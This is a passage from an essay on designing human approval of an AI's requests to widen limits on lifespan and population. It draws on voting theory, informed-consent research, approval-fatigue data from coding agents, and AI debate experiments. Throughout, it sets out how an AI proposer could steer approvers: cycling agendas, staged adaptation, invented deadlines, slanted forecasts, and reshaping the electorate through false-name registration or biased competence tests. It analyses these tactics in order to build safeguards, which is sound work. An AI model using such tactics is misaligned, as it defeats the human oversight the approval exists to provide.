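There is a good case that the voters who reach 145 have learned from experience. At the first vote nobody has lived in a society with a bound of 105, and a refusal of 145 may reflect little more than unfamiliarity. By the third vote people know how pensions, careers and families coped with 125. If the first vote bound everyone afterwards, the least experienced voters would overrule the later ones. A farmer in 1700 might well have turned down a world of cities, wage labor and small families, and few of his descendants would wish he had been able to veto it.

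The case that this is manipulation starts with the voters wanting ten more years *whatever happened* after the last vote. Their ideal would still have risen to 115 if the bound of 105 had made everyone miserable, so they aren't responding to evidence. The AI also chose each step because it expected people to get used to the one before. Although a majority approved each step, no majority that started at 85 approved the whole change. After enough steps, people may have given up things that the first voters would have fought to keep, and no longer notice the loss.

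Which account is right depends partly on whether a bad result would have stopped the sequence. People are learning if they want to return to 90 after seeing the higher bound go badly, and want 115 after seeing it go well. A trial in a few regions could help show this, because people in a region that stayed at 85 could study the results from a region at 105. If they want the higher bound too, the evidence has persuaded people who had no chance to get used to it. If only the people living with the higher bound want more, habit is the likelier explanation, though they may also know things that outsiders don't.

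Even if people learn honestly, the AI still influences them, because it chooses which experiences they learn from. For example, it could start with the region where the treatment is likely to go best.

### Leading a majority in circles

In *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, McKelvey (1976) proved that when voters decide more than one variable by majority rule, a proposer can almost always lead them from any starting point to any other through a series of successful votes, without anyone changing their mind. In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, McKelvey (1979) extended this to much more general preferences and noted that the end point can be worse for everybody than some alternative.

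For example, three voters rank the current bounds and three plans, P, Q and R, which each change lifespan, population and births differently. The rankings come from *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023).

| Voter | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Present bounds | R | Q | P |
| Ben | Q | P | Present bounds | R |
| Cara | P | Present bounds | R | Q |

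The AI likes R best, then Q, then P, and the present bounds least. It first proposes P, and Ben and Cara vote for it. It then proposes Q against P, and Ana and Ben vote for Q. Finally it proposes R against Q, and Ana and Cara vote for R. R wins even though all three voters prefer the present bounds to it.

McKelvey's result requires at least two dimensions and no option that beats every other. Such an option almost never exists when there are two or more dimensions. The proposer must know everyone's preferences and be free to make any number of proposals, in any order and any distance apart. At each vote, voters must support the option they prefer, however slightly, without considering later votes.

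Ali and colleagues show that foresight may not help voters if the proposer can choose each proposal after seeing the result of the previous vote. Suppose everyone knows that there will be three votes. If the voters refuse P, the AI has two votes left, which is enough to take them from the present bounds to Q. If they accept P, they will end up with R. Ana and Cara prefer R to Q, so they vote for P, although Ana likes P least of all. The voters would all be better off if they could commit to refusing every proposal, but they can't.

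Ali and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds, the proposer gets its favorite outcome from any starting point exactly when the problem is *manipulable*, meaning that for every outcome except the proposer's favorite, there is another that both the proposer and a majority prefer. With a single variable, the condition normally fails. If the median voter wants 100 and the AI wants the highest bound possible, no increase can win a majority once the bound is 100 or more. With three or more dimensions and voters who judge by distance, the condition almost always holds.

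This creates a problem for grants that cover linked variables together. In a stationary population, lifespan, births and population have only two independent dimensions, but a vote that also sets how long the permission lasts has three. Ali and colleagues find that a proposer can gain from adding an issue even when that issue already stands where the proposer wants it. *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models* (Shepsle, 1979) considers voting on one dimension at a time as a response to McKelvey. This would limit what a proposer can gain by adding issues, but it would separate variables that people need to consider together.

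### How far the circles reach in practice

These results would be more alarming if legislatures often cycled among proposals. Feld and Grofman point out in *Partial single peakedness* that theory seems to make cycles common, but that observers of actual group decisions have found them very rare.

*Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) offers part of an explanation. In two dimensions, a *median line* has no more than half the voters' ideal points on either side. The smallest circle that touches every median line is called the *yolk*, and its radius *r* measures how far the voters are from having a stable majority choice. One vote can move the outcome at most 2*r* further from the center of the yolk, so *k* votes can move it at most 2*kr*. If the yolk has a radius of 0.1, moving the outcome from the center to a point 10 units away takes at least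 50 votes, and the proposals must swing widely from one side to the other.

A limit on the size of each change makes it even harder to lead voters astray. In their example, the yolk has a radius of 1 and no proposal may be more than 6 units from the current position. One vote can then move the outcome outward by at most 0.58 at a distance of 10 from the center, and by at most 0.2 at a distance of 30. They expect the yolk to be small in most electorates, so a committee of three is much easier to lead astray than a nation.

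Some of this protection exists because human proposers rarely know everyone's preferences or have time to draft 50 carefully chosen proposals. An AI that predicts votes well and drafts proposals quickly would be closer to the proposer in McKelvey's theorem. The main limit might then be how many proposals voters are willing to consider.

### What a 64% majority prevents

Requiring a larger majority can prevent the cycles. Caplin and Nalebuff (1988), in *On 64%-Majority Rule*, proved that a 64% rule eliminates them if voters' attitudes are similar enough. Roughly, they assumed that each voter prefers options closer to their ideal point, and that these ideal points cluster around one center instead of splitting into opposing groups. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) later reached the same threshold under more general conditions.

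Under these conditions, a straight cut through the average of all the ideal points leaves at most 1 − 1/*e* of the voters, or about 63.2%, on either side, however many dimensions there are. Any rival to the average voter's favorite appeals only to people on one side of such a cut, so it can't reach 64%.

Without such restrictions, cycles are possible under any rule short of unanimity. Ana, Ben and Cara have no common center, and every plan in their example passed with two votes out of three, or 66.7%. Side payments cause a similar problem because everyone wants the money to go to someone different. Ali and colleagues show that a proposer who can attach payments to a policy can get its favorite outcome under any voting rule that gives no single voter a veto. In their model, the proposer ends up paying no one.

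The 64% rule also does not address adaptation. If everyone wants ten years more than the current bound, the votes for 105, 125 and 145 are all unanimous. A higher threshold makes good changes harder to approve as well as bad ones.

### Rules for the proposer

Letting only humans propose changes would prevent the AI from choosing the exact wording and timing, but the human proposers would then hold the monopoly, as they do in Romer and Rosenthal's model. The AI would also keep considerable influence if it forecasts the consequences, because voters compare a proposal with what they expect after a refusal. Suppose the AI forecasts that a refusal will leave people as badly off as a bound of 75 would. A voter with an ideal of 100 who believes this will accept 125 instead of 115. Each year by which the forecast lowers the perceived reversion point raises the highest bound she will accept by a year.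 If an official asks the AI which bounds are workable, the AI also supplies a shortlist that largely determines what goes on the ballot.

Requiring the AI to offer several alternatives isn't enough, because an AI told to offer three could offer 115, 130 and 150. The rule works if opponents can add their own option. When only one variable is at stake, they can put 100 on the ballot, and it will beat the others. The AI's forecasts can still influence the vote. If it has studied 115 for years and can forecast little about 100, cautious voters may prefer 115 because they know more about it.

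With several variables, extra options can start a cycle, and the order of voting then matters. Feld and colleagues note that British and American parliamentary procedure normally puts the status quo last, so whatever survives the earlier votes must still beat it. This would have protected Ana, Ben and Cara, who would all have rejected R in the final vote. The AI could have got P at best. But the protection depends on parliamentary practice, which varies. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* shows that agendas have more influence, even over voters who think ahead, once the analysis includes every type of agenda that common practice allows.

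A review of cumulative change applies the same idea over decades. People periodically compare the current bounds with those of a fixed date, say 2030, as well as with last year's. The review would catch a cycle that had left everyone worse off, but it works much less well when people's preferences adapt to the changes. By the time the bound is 145, people want 155 and a return to 85 looks terrible to them, so they readily approve the whole change. Only a rule that gave weight to the views of 2030 would stop them, and that rule would let people who have since died overrule those now alive. The review also needs an estimate of how the world would have developed under the old bounds, and after decades of change the AI may be the only one able to produce it.

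People could instead approve a whole trajectory at the start, such as 105 now, 125 in twenty years and 145 in forty. Voters who want 95 would refuse that, so nobody could lead them to 145 in small steps. But voters would lose the chance to learn from the early steps, unless the plan made each later step depend on results. A fixed schedule can also help the proposer. Ali and colleagues give an example in which a proposer gets its favorite outcome only by committing to follow a refusal with something worse, a threat it wouldn't carry out if it could choose later. And because a forty-year plan depends on forty years of forecasts, voters have little evidence to check it against when they approve it.

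Waiting periods between votes let people see some real results, which they need in order to learn, but they also give people time to get used to the new bound. If the AI proposed 125 the day after people accepted 105, their ideal would still be about 95 and they would refuse, but twenty years later they might agree. The results may also come too slowly to help. After a ten-year wait, people would still rely mostly on the AI's forecast of how the treatment turns out.

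An AI that forecasts can also shorten the wait by predicting that the chance to act will soon pass. Ali and colleagues report that deadlines strengthen a proposer, while earlier work found that unlimited opportunity to reconsider severely weakens a proposer. A proposer without a natural deadline therefore gains by inventing one. Approvers could require that any deadline the AI predicts be independently confirmed, and they could keep the right to reopen the decision afterwards, although reopening it would achieve little after a permanent injection.

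Designers could also let the AI predict illness and population but not how people will vote, since every method of steering in this section requires it to predict votes. The AI would then ask worse questions, however, because it could no longer favor the bounds that people are likely to approve.

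## Whether the approver understands what is being approved

An AI could write a fair ballot, describe its treatment honestly and still win an approval that protects nobody, if the people who voted yes didn't understand what they were agreeing to. Doctors have long faced the same problem, because patients have to authorize operations that their surgeons understand far better than they do.

### The conditions of informed consent

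*Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) lists five parts of informed consent. The person receives all the relevant information (disclosure), grasps it and what it means for her situation (understanding), is free from coercion (voluntariness), is able to make the decision (capacity, or competence), and then decides.

For a proposal to end ageing, disclosure would cover every permission being granted, the illness that affects one patient in fifty, the effect on births and population, and what happens if people refuse. A doctor who recommends a hernia operation knows most of the equivalent facts, but nobody knows how taking a new drug for eighty years affects people, so an honest disclosure would include a long list of unknowns.

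*A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (Faden and Beauchamp, 1986) divides understanding into two parts: understanding *that* one is authorizing something, and understanding *what* one is authorizing. A voter lacks the first if she thinks a binding referendum is an opinion poll. She lacks the second if she thinks the grant only lets volunteers take a drug, when it also raises the limit on world population to 19.5 billion.

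Deliberate manipulation is the obvious threat to voluntary approval, but an approver's circumstances can also distort the choice. An 85-year-old legislator with heart failure may find it very hard to weigh his own survival against the number of children other people can have.

The competence test is harder to apply. A doctor asks whether a patient can understand the particular decision, and most adults can understand a hernia operation. It isn't clear that anyone can understand a two-hundred-year plan for a population that doesn't age. If nobody can, the AI has to propose something simpler.

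Faden and Beauchamp also distinguish between consent as a person's own autonomous authorization and consent that is effective under an institution's rules. A signature can be effective even if the signer never read the form. An AI that checks only whether a valid vote took place will move the bound after either kind of consent.

Philosophers disagree about how much a person has to understand to give valid consent. Bromwich and Millum (2013) hold that consent can be valid even if the person doesn't understand some of what the other side ought to disclose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* discusses a patient who fails to understand a simple explanation through her own neglect. Some philosophers think a fair opportunity to understand is enough then. But a doctor who notices that a patient has misunderstood a serious risk should at least try to explain it again.

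A fair opportunity to understand the plan seems too weak a standard for widening a bound. The approval is meant to catch the AI's mistakes, and an approver who doesn't understand the plan won't catch them, however good their opportunity was. The result also affects other people, who aren't to blame for the approver's failure to understand.

A person needs to understand much less to refuse a change than to approve it. Doctors may not force a useful operation on a competent adult, even if he refuses it because of a simple misunderstanding. Similarly, the old bound stays in force after a refusal, even an ill-informed one, and moving it should take more than an ill-informed approval.

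### How much people understand when they consent

Tam and colleagues combined the results of 103 studies that tested what participants in clinical trials, or their parents or guardians, had understood.

| What the participant understood | Share of participants (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Freedom to withdraw at any time | 75.8% (70.6–80.3) |
| Nature of the study, meaning that it was research | 74.7% (68.8–79.8) |
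| Voluntary nature of taking part | 74.7% (67.9–80.5) |
| Potential benefits | 74.0% (65.0–81.3) |
| Purpose of the study | 69.6% (63.5–75.1) |
| Potential risks and side effects | 67.0% (57.4–75.4) |
| Confidentiality | 66.2% (55.3–75.7) |
| Availability of other treatment after withdrawing | 64.1% (53.7–73.4) |
| That the study was comparing treatments | 62.9% (45.5–77.5) |
| That the treatment might not work | 62.4% (50.1–73.2) |
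| At least one risk, by name | 54.9% (43.3–65.0) |
| Placebo | 53.3% (38.4–67.6) |
| Randomization | 52.1% (41.3–62.7) |

Two-thirds of participants understood the risks by the studies' own measures, but only 54.9% could name at least one. If voters knew no more than that, a wider bound could pass by 60% to 40% with up to three-quarters of the yes votes coming from people who couldn't name any.

Even these figures may be too high. Participants who had to answer in their own words did worse on several components than those who chose from a list and could have guessed. A treatment for ageing would start with phase I trials, the earliest tests of a drug in humans. Participants in these trials were more likely to miss that the treatment might not work, although they knew more about the risks.

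Understanding of the components had not improved in thirty years. Tam and colleagues suggest this may be because trials have become more complicated or because researchers haven't put in enough effort. They also say their analysis may have lacked the statistical power to detect an improvement.

Asking people whether they understand doesn't help much. *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021) describes a study of 105 patients in Argentina in which 51.4% rated their own knowledge of the trial as high, but only 14.3% scored high on a test of it. In a Canadian study, 18% of participants admitted they hadn't read the whole information letter, and 10% said they had been afraid to ask questions.

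Some results are better. In *Understanding Informed Consent*, a 2026 Romanian study, people scored 6.81 out of 8 on average after reading a standard consent scenario. But that test has no validated threshold for a good score, and a standard scenario is simpler than a plan to end ageing.

### When nobody can check the plan

A patient who doubts her surgeon can ask another surgeon, but approvers who doubt an AI's plan may find no human able to check it, since the plan could depend on biology that only AI systems have worked through. They are then deciding whether to trust the AI. That can be reasonable, just as it is reasonable to board a plane without understanding jet engines. But passengers can look at the record of millions of earlier flights, while the first treatment for ageing has no such record.

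The problem is worse if the forecasts come from the AI requesting approval. Approvers can at least compare its early forecasts with what happens. If the AI predicts that 2% of patients will fall ill in the first year, and 2% do, approvers have some reason to believe its forecast for the fifth year, but very little to believe its forecast for the hundredth.

An AI might also predict that people will later be glad they said yes. The Stanford entry on consent considers patients who refuse a treatment that a highly reliable algorithm predicts they would later welcome. Even a perfectly accurate prediction of this kind could be a poor reason to approve, because the treatment might itself change the patients' minds.

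### A life nobody has lived

The best-known version of this problem comes from the philosopher L. A. Paul's 2014 book *Transformative Experience*. In a review of the debate that followed, also titled *Transformative Experience*, Villiger (2024) summarizes Paul's main argument as a claim about two kinds of change. An experience is *epistemically transformative* if it teaches a person something she could not have learned without it, and *personally transformative* if it changes her point of view, including what she cares about most.

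Tasting durian for the first time is an example of the first kind. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Transformative Experience*, someone who hears that the fruit smells like dead rats still can't know what it is like to eat or how she will value it. Becoming a parent is Paul's main example of both kinds at once.

Such experiences are a problem for the usual account of rational choice, in which a person imagines each outcome, judges how good it would be for her and picks the best. She can't judge an outcome if she can't know what it would be like. If the outcome would also change her preferences, it isn't clear whether she should judge it by her present preferences or her future ones.

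A woman of 40 considering an ageless life faces both difficulties. She doesn't know what it is like to be 200 and healthy, with no old age ahead of her. By then she may also have stopped caring about the family and work she wanted the extra time for.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* sets out the main replies. Harman and Krishnamurthy argue that people can learn a lot from similar experiences, such as caring for a much younger sibling before having a child. The woman could likewise learn from healthy 90-year-olds, second careers and friendships that have lasted sixty years. Paul answered Harman that if the earlier experience was similar enough, becoming a parent was no longer transformative for that person. This answer protects Paul's definition but leaves open whether an ageless life would fit it.

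Sharadin points to features of an experience that people can know about without having had it. Parents lose sleep and money, and most people know what a shortage of either is like. Similar features of an ageless life include freedom from frailty, a much longer working life, and knowing one's great-great-grandchildren.

Kind thinks imagining a transformative experience is harder than imagining an ordinary one but not a different kind of task. Someone can imagine being a parent, for example, by starting from babysitting and scaling up. If that's right, people can imagine living to 130 better than living to 1,000, which is a reason to propose the smaller change first.

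Arpaly blames details that never occur to us. Few people have considered that if a giraffe drank coffee, the coffee would be cold before it reached the stomach. Someone looking forward to centuries of travel may overlook that her boss won't grow old either. On this view, a thorough list of consequences would help a lot, and an AI could be very good at compiling one.

Moss is more pessimistic. Suppose half of all mothers describe childbirth as miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who may decline one can't rely on the overall figure, because the lower one may apply to her. The first people to take a treatment for ageing would be volunteers unusually keen on long life, so their contentment would be weak evidence about everyone else's.

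The replies work worst for gaining or losing a sense, where a person may have no similar experience to build on. An ageless life seems closer to parenthood. At 41, a treated woman lives much like any other healthy person of 41, and her life becomes unfamiliar only slowly. If the treatment is a yearly dose, she can keep deciding about the next few years, which she can imagine fairly well. Her preferences can still change a lot in that time, as voters' preferences do when they get used to each new bound.

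Paul's argument doesn't support refusing either. Growing frail and dying are transformative too, and a woman of 40 can't fully imagine them, though she can at least talk to people who have grown old.

People who vote on a bound are in a slightly easier position than she is. They decide whether others *may* live to 150, and the rate of illness and the number of births probably matter more to that decision than what being 150 feels like. But they can't leave the whole question to each patient, because everybody would live in a society where few people die of old age.

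### Approving hundreds of small actions

The largest body of evidence on how people approve an AI's requests comes from programming. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked its user for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. It also described *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August, users were accepting 97% of requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

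A high acceptance rate proves little by itself, because most commands are harmless. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary request. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. Fatigue explains that drop, but it can't explain why they approved about 83% early on. They may not have read or understood the commands. They were working in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, so the experiment probably overstates how careless people are.

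People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic published a study of agent autonomy in February 2026, and The Decoder reports that new users let the agent run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions. A summary on jc-aiwiki puts the figure at more than 40% for people with at least 750 sessions. The same summary reports that experienced users interrupt the agent more often, about 9% of the time compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to have moved from checking each step to watching for trouble. Part of the rise in sessions without approvals comes from configuration, since users had to change the default settings to avoid the requests.

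By June 2026, nearly half of Claude Code's command-line users had written standing permissions that let some commands run without approval requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the approval checks switched off.

Anthropic responded with *auto mode*, in which a second AI model, the classifier, reviews the agent's actions and blocks risky ones. Auto mode became the default for most subscribers in August. The classifier blocked 89% of the commands from the experiment. It stopped 800 that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only 6 that it had allowed. That gap is hard to dismiss, even though Anthropic reported these results for its own product.

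The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but never the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't mislead it. Human approvers do need explanations, but they could study what a plan would do before reading the AI's reasons for it.

In a test of the March version on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far, the classifier missed 17%. In most of the misses, it identified the danger but treated something the user had said earlier as permission. For example, it let the agent overwrite a project's history because the user had asked for some proposed changes to be cleaned up. A classifier can check whether a person has agreed to something, but it can't agree on the person's behalf. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

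### From permission prompts to a vote on lifespan

In a short talk, *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman proposed a stricter kind of approval. An AI would have to ask before any consequential action, such as making a large payment or firing someone. The human would have to understand the reasons for the action and its benefits and drawbacks, not just click "okay", so the AI might have to teach them the background and even quiz them.

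Schulman called the idea "deeply flawed". He expected strong pressure to drop it, because companies run by AI could move much faster without it. He was more worried that regulators would use the rule to stop AI from doing useful work, and compared this with New York's subway conductors, who he said still have jobs because their union lobbied for them.

The pressure is easy to see in programming. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its business plans complete about 25% more batches of code changes. But the company also dropped routine approvals because they caught little. Schulman's version of approval might catch more, though it would take far more of people's time.

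Results from coding carry over only partly to a vote on the human lifespan. Such votes would be rare, so fatigue should matter less. Approvers would know that the decision was important, and would have months to consider it, experts to consult and opponents pointing out the dangers. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but only 3% of its individual requests. Users may reject a plan just because they want to revise it, so these rates don't measure how many dangers they catch, but people do seem to look harder at a whole plan than at a single step.

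Large decisions also have a disadvantage, because mistakes can take much longer to discover. Programmers often find out within minutes that they shouldn't have approved a command, and they can learn from it. People who wrongly approve a wider bound may not find out for decades, and someone else may cast the next vote.

A large approval also creates the need for many smaller ones. Once people have approved a treatment for ageing, somebody has to approve the clinics, doses, exceptions and renewals. After dozens of renewals, the approvers may well be approving them without reading them.

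### Advisers who argue against each other

If a plan is too complicated for people to check, a second AI could present them with the arguments against it. This is the idea behind *debate*, in which two equally capable systems defend opposite answers and a human judge decides between them.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this with 507 people across five experiments. The questions covered ten unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life. Each participant chose between a true statement and a false one, read an exchange between AI systems and then chose again. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to begin with a false belief about the general topic.

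Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, who argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change. Even after debate, 42% of judges picked the false statement, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

When Carro and colleagues combined people's independent votes, weighting each by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Accuracy was no higher after the debate (63.0%) or after a short group discussion (62.2%). This slightly favors having approvers vote privately before they discuss anything.

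*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested judges on claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after they heard a single adviser. The single adviser tended to make judges more confident whether or not they were right. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reviews earlier work which found that judges agreed more often with a stronger adviser and became less accurate as a result. So approvers who hear only from the AI that made the proposal may do worse as that AI improves.

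Weaker AI judges can't reliably take the humans' place. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to about 79% after debate, though that drop could be due to chance.

Every question in these experiments had a correct answer that the researchers knew. Carro and colleagues cite other work in which debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at identifying the right answer. Nobody yet knows what a society would look like after a century without ageing, and if both debaters share a blind spot, neither will mention it. No fact settles whether thirty more years are worth a one-in-fifty chance of serious illness. Debate suits narrower questions, such as whether the trial ran long enough to detect the illness.

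### Trials, tests and time

Small trials give approvers evidence that doesn't depend on the AI's forecasts. If an illness strikes a fraction *p* of patients, the chance that a trial of *n* people includes at least one case is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a treatment causes an illness in one patient in fifty, a trial of 150 people has about a 95% chance of including a case. In general, a trial needs about 3/*p* people to have that chance, where *p* is the fraction of patients affected. For an illness that kills one patient in 10,000, that is about 30,000 people, and if eight billion people had the treatment, the illness would kill 800,000 of them.

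If a treatment causes an illness that appears only after twenty years, a larger trial won't reveal it any sooner. Approvers have to wait twenty years or limit their approval to what the trial has covered. A trial of a few thousand people is also too small to affect pensions or population, so it can't test the consequences that matter most to people who don't take the treatment.

Trials do help with Paul's problem, because the first patients can describe what their lives are like. Their reports would be the best available evidence of this, but the treatment may also have changed what they value. If the treatment is a yearly dose, some patients may stop taking it, and their reasons may be more informative than the satisfaction of those who continue.

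A test before the vote, like Schulman's quiz, would show whether people had understood the proposal. There is less evidence that a quiz improves understanding. In *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process*, Nishimura, Carey and colleagues (2013) reviewed 54 attempts to improve consent in randomized trials, and only three of them used quizzes or similar feedback. In the one that clearly worked, elderly volunteers who got any answer wrong had to repeat the quiz, up to three times. They scored 89%, and the others scored 69%. But repeating the same quiz partly teaches people the answers to its questions, so the higher score may overstate how much their understanding improved.

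Nishimura and colleagues found stronger evidence for clearer consent forms, which raised scores by an average of 1.73 standard deviations, and longer conversations, which raised them by 0.53. Videos and computer presentations had no clear effect. The average for forms may overstate their benefit, since only 41% of the attempts to improve a form produced a significant gain. Another promising method is *teach-back*, in which patients explain the plan in their own words. *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* cites a 2021 survey in which only 17% of hospital residents said they routinely asked patients to do this.

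In a clinic, a patient who fails the test gets another explanation, but officials running a referendum can't sit down with every voter, and excluding those who fail would change who decides. The officials could instead test the explanation before the vote by asking a random sample of 400 voters to name the main risk and say what happens to births. A sample of that size would estimate the share of voters who understand to within about five percentage points. If too few could answer, the officials would postpone the vote and write a better explanation.

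Waiting periods give people time to read that account and ask questions. They may also lower approval. *The CORBEL matrix on informed consent in clinical studies* summarizes a review of 14 studies in which consent rates tended to be lower when people had more information and more time to reflect. An AI that gains from approval therefore has a reason to argue against the delay.

People also forget over time. Tam and colleagues found that participants were less likely to be able to name a risk the later researchers tested them. If the vote comes long after the explanation, officials should therefore send the explanation again and run the test shortly before the vote.

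## Whose approval counts

Excluding voters who fail a test of understanding can reverse a result. Suppose 480 of 1,000 voters support a higher bound on lifespan and 520 oppose it. If officials disqualify 41 of the opponents, the higher bound wins by 480 votes to 479.

An AI that acts on human approval needs to know whose approval counts. This is hard to settle for a treatment for ageing, because the decision to take it is individual but widespread use affects pensions, births, population and how long people hold on to power.

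### Six candidates

In most software today, the user gives the approval. That works for a programmer's own files, since she loses the most if she is careless. But if a user asks an AI to end ageing and then approves the wider range herself, she is deciding for eight billion people.

The developer understands the system better and can switch it off, but it may also expect to profit from the treatment. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) argues that AI labs already exercise "private, unaccountable sovereignty" when they define truth and appropriate behavior for a global audience. The length of human life matters much more than how a chatbot behaves. A developer has a much stronger claim to refuse than to approve, because a company that finds a fault in its AI should stop it whatever the public wants.

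A national government can change pensions, retirement ages and terms of office along with the bound. The difficulty is that other countries may do the same. A country with 1% of the world's people could double its population and raise the world total by only 1%, but if every country did so, the total would double.

A global body could set one limit for everyone, though no existing body licenses even medicines for the whole world. The obvious model is the United Nations General Assembly, where each country has one vote, so Tuvalu's roughly ten thousand people have the same vote as India's 1.4 billion. Weighting votes by population would give India and China together about a third of the total.

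Letting each person decide is attractive because nobody has to take the treatment or go without it on someone else's orders. Under the condition in *Defining the demos*, any group of people may run their own affairs for mutual benefit as long as they don't impose harms on outsiders. A billion people drawing state pensions for eighty years would violate that condition, even though one woman living to 150 on her own savings would easily meet it. A government could reduce the harm by making treated people wait longer for a pension and leave public office after a fixed term, but those terms would themselves need collective approval.

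The last candidate is everyone affected, which sounds like the fairest answer until somebody tries to draw up the list.

Whichever body decides, it could hand the question to experts. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) examines the claim that a large public would decide better. This claim often rests on the jury theorem, which says that if voters judge independently and each is more likely than not to be right, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the number of voters grows. If each voter is right 55% of the time, a majority vote of 101 people is right about 84% of the time. But a majority vote of eleven experts who are each right 80% of the time is right about 99% of the time. The theorem also assumes that a right answer exists, which is plausible for the rate of side effects but much less plausible for whether people ought to live to 150.

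### Everyone affected

The *all-affected principle* holds that people whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, attribute much of the principle's appeal to its simplicity. But nobody knows who is affected until they know what the decision will be. A farmer abroad may face higher food prices if voters approve the treatment, but will notice nothing if they refuse it. Organizers must decide whether to send her a ballot before they know the result.

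Goodin, in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007), concluded that the all-affected principle has to cover everyone whom any possible decision might affect, including decisions on questions that nobody has yet put on the agenda. This would give nearly everyone a say on nearly everything. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts Goodin's reading as the only coherent one and argues that the principle then can't draw boundaries, which is what people wanted it for.

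A narrower version of the principle would have to answer two questions that *The All Affected Principle* (Angell and Huseby, 2020) raises: which interests count, and whether a person must be actually, probably or only possibly affected. The principle also doesn't obviously lead to equal votes. If a say depends on having something at stake, a healthy 20-year-old with 130 years to gain might deserve more votes than a 90-year-old. But the 90-year-old might deserve more, because they may die before a second vote.

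The main rival is the *all-subjected principle*, which *Who Should Decide?* (2024) discusses alongside it. Under this principle, the people who must obey a decision should have a say in it. That suits a national pension law, but it would give the farmer abroad no vote on another country's population.

Voting can't settle whose approval counts either, because a vote on who may vote already needs a list of voters. The lawyer Ivor Jennings wrote in 1956 that "the people cannot decide until someone decides who are the people", and in 1983 the political scientist Frederick Whelan called this the *boundary problem*.

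Arrhenius, in *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, replies to Whelan's objection that a theory of democracy can state who ought to have a say without also being a procedure for drawing up the list of those people. That seems right, and it removes the paradox, but it doesn't help a designer who has to give the AI an actual electorate. In practice the first list has to come from existing institutions, and its defenders will have to argue that it is acceptable without claiming that everyone affected chose it.

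### Children and people not yet born

A ten-year-old will live with the result longer than any voter. Arrhenius treats competence as a separate boundary problem from that of beings who can't take part at all. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues suggest in a footnote to *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) that dedicated representatives might speak for small children and animals, but they don't say who would appoint them.

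A time limit can give some children a say without a guardian. If a grant allows new treatments for only five years, everyone who was at least 13 at the first vote will be at least 18 and able to vote on its renewal.

People who don't exist yet are harder to include. In *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, Tännsjö argues that we can't affect people who will live several generations from now, so leaving them out doesn't breach the principle. The usual argument for this view is that large decisions change who meets whom and when they have children. The people born in 2150 under one policy would not be the same people born under another, so neither group can complain that the other policy would have been better for them.

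This is a neat defense of the principle, but I doubt it settles the practical issue. People born in 2150 will have to live under whatever rules survive, and they could find that people born in 2010 still hold most of the offices and land.

Giving future people proxy votes creates another problem, because the decision changes how many of them there will be. Suppose a hundred million people will exist only if voters raise the population bound. Their proxy would presumably vote to raise it. Refusing would not bring other people into existence whose proxy would vote against raising it, so the electorate would automatically contain a bloc in favor of growth. It seems safer to guarantee whoever is born a minimum level of resources, housing and access to office than to guess how they would vote.

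### An AI that can change the electorate

A treatment for ageing would change the electorate even if the AI didn't intend that. Suppose everyone lives to exactly 73 and can vote from 18. If the treatment lets everyone live to exactly 150, then once the population has stabilised, voters older than 73 make up 77 of every 132, or 58%. A majority of voters would then owe their lives to the earlier approval. They would have excellent reasons to keep it, but a vote on whether to withdraw it would no longer be much of a check on the AI.

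An AI that scores better when people vote yes has reason to influence whose votes are counted. It could offer the treatment first where support is strongest, so that more supporters survive to the next vote. It could design a competence test that opponents tend to fail, or register supporters under several names. Conitzer and colleagues discuss this last tactic as a failure of *false-name-proofness*, the property that nobody can gain by taking part more than once. If the law ever gave votes to artificial minds, the AI could create as many supporters as its computers could run.

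None of this involves persuasion, so a rule against manipulating voters wouldn't cover it. The approval process is still riggable in the sense Armstrong and colleagues defined, because the AI's actions change the answer it can expect.

Officials could freeze the electoral roll before the AI makes its proposal and keep the AI out of registration. That should work well for one vote, but over decades a frozen roll would exclude everyone who comes of age, and if the treatment succeeds, the original voters won't die out. A better rule would admit new voters by criteria fixed in advance, such as age, and report results separately for people who were on the earlier roll. If adding the new voters reverses the outcome, investigators should find out how they got on the roll.

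### Who may change the rule

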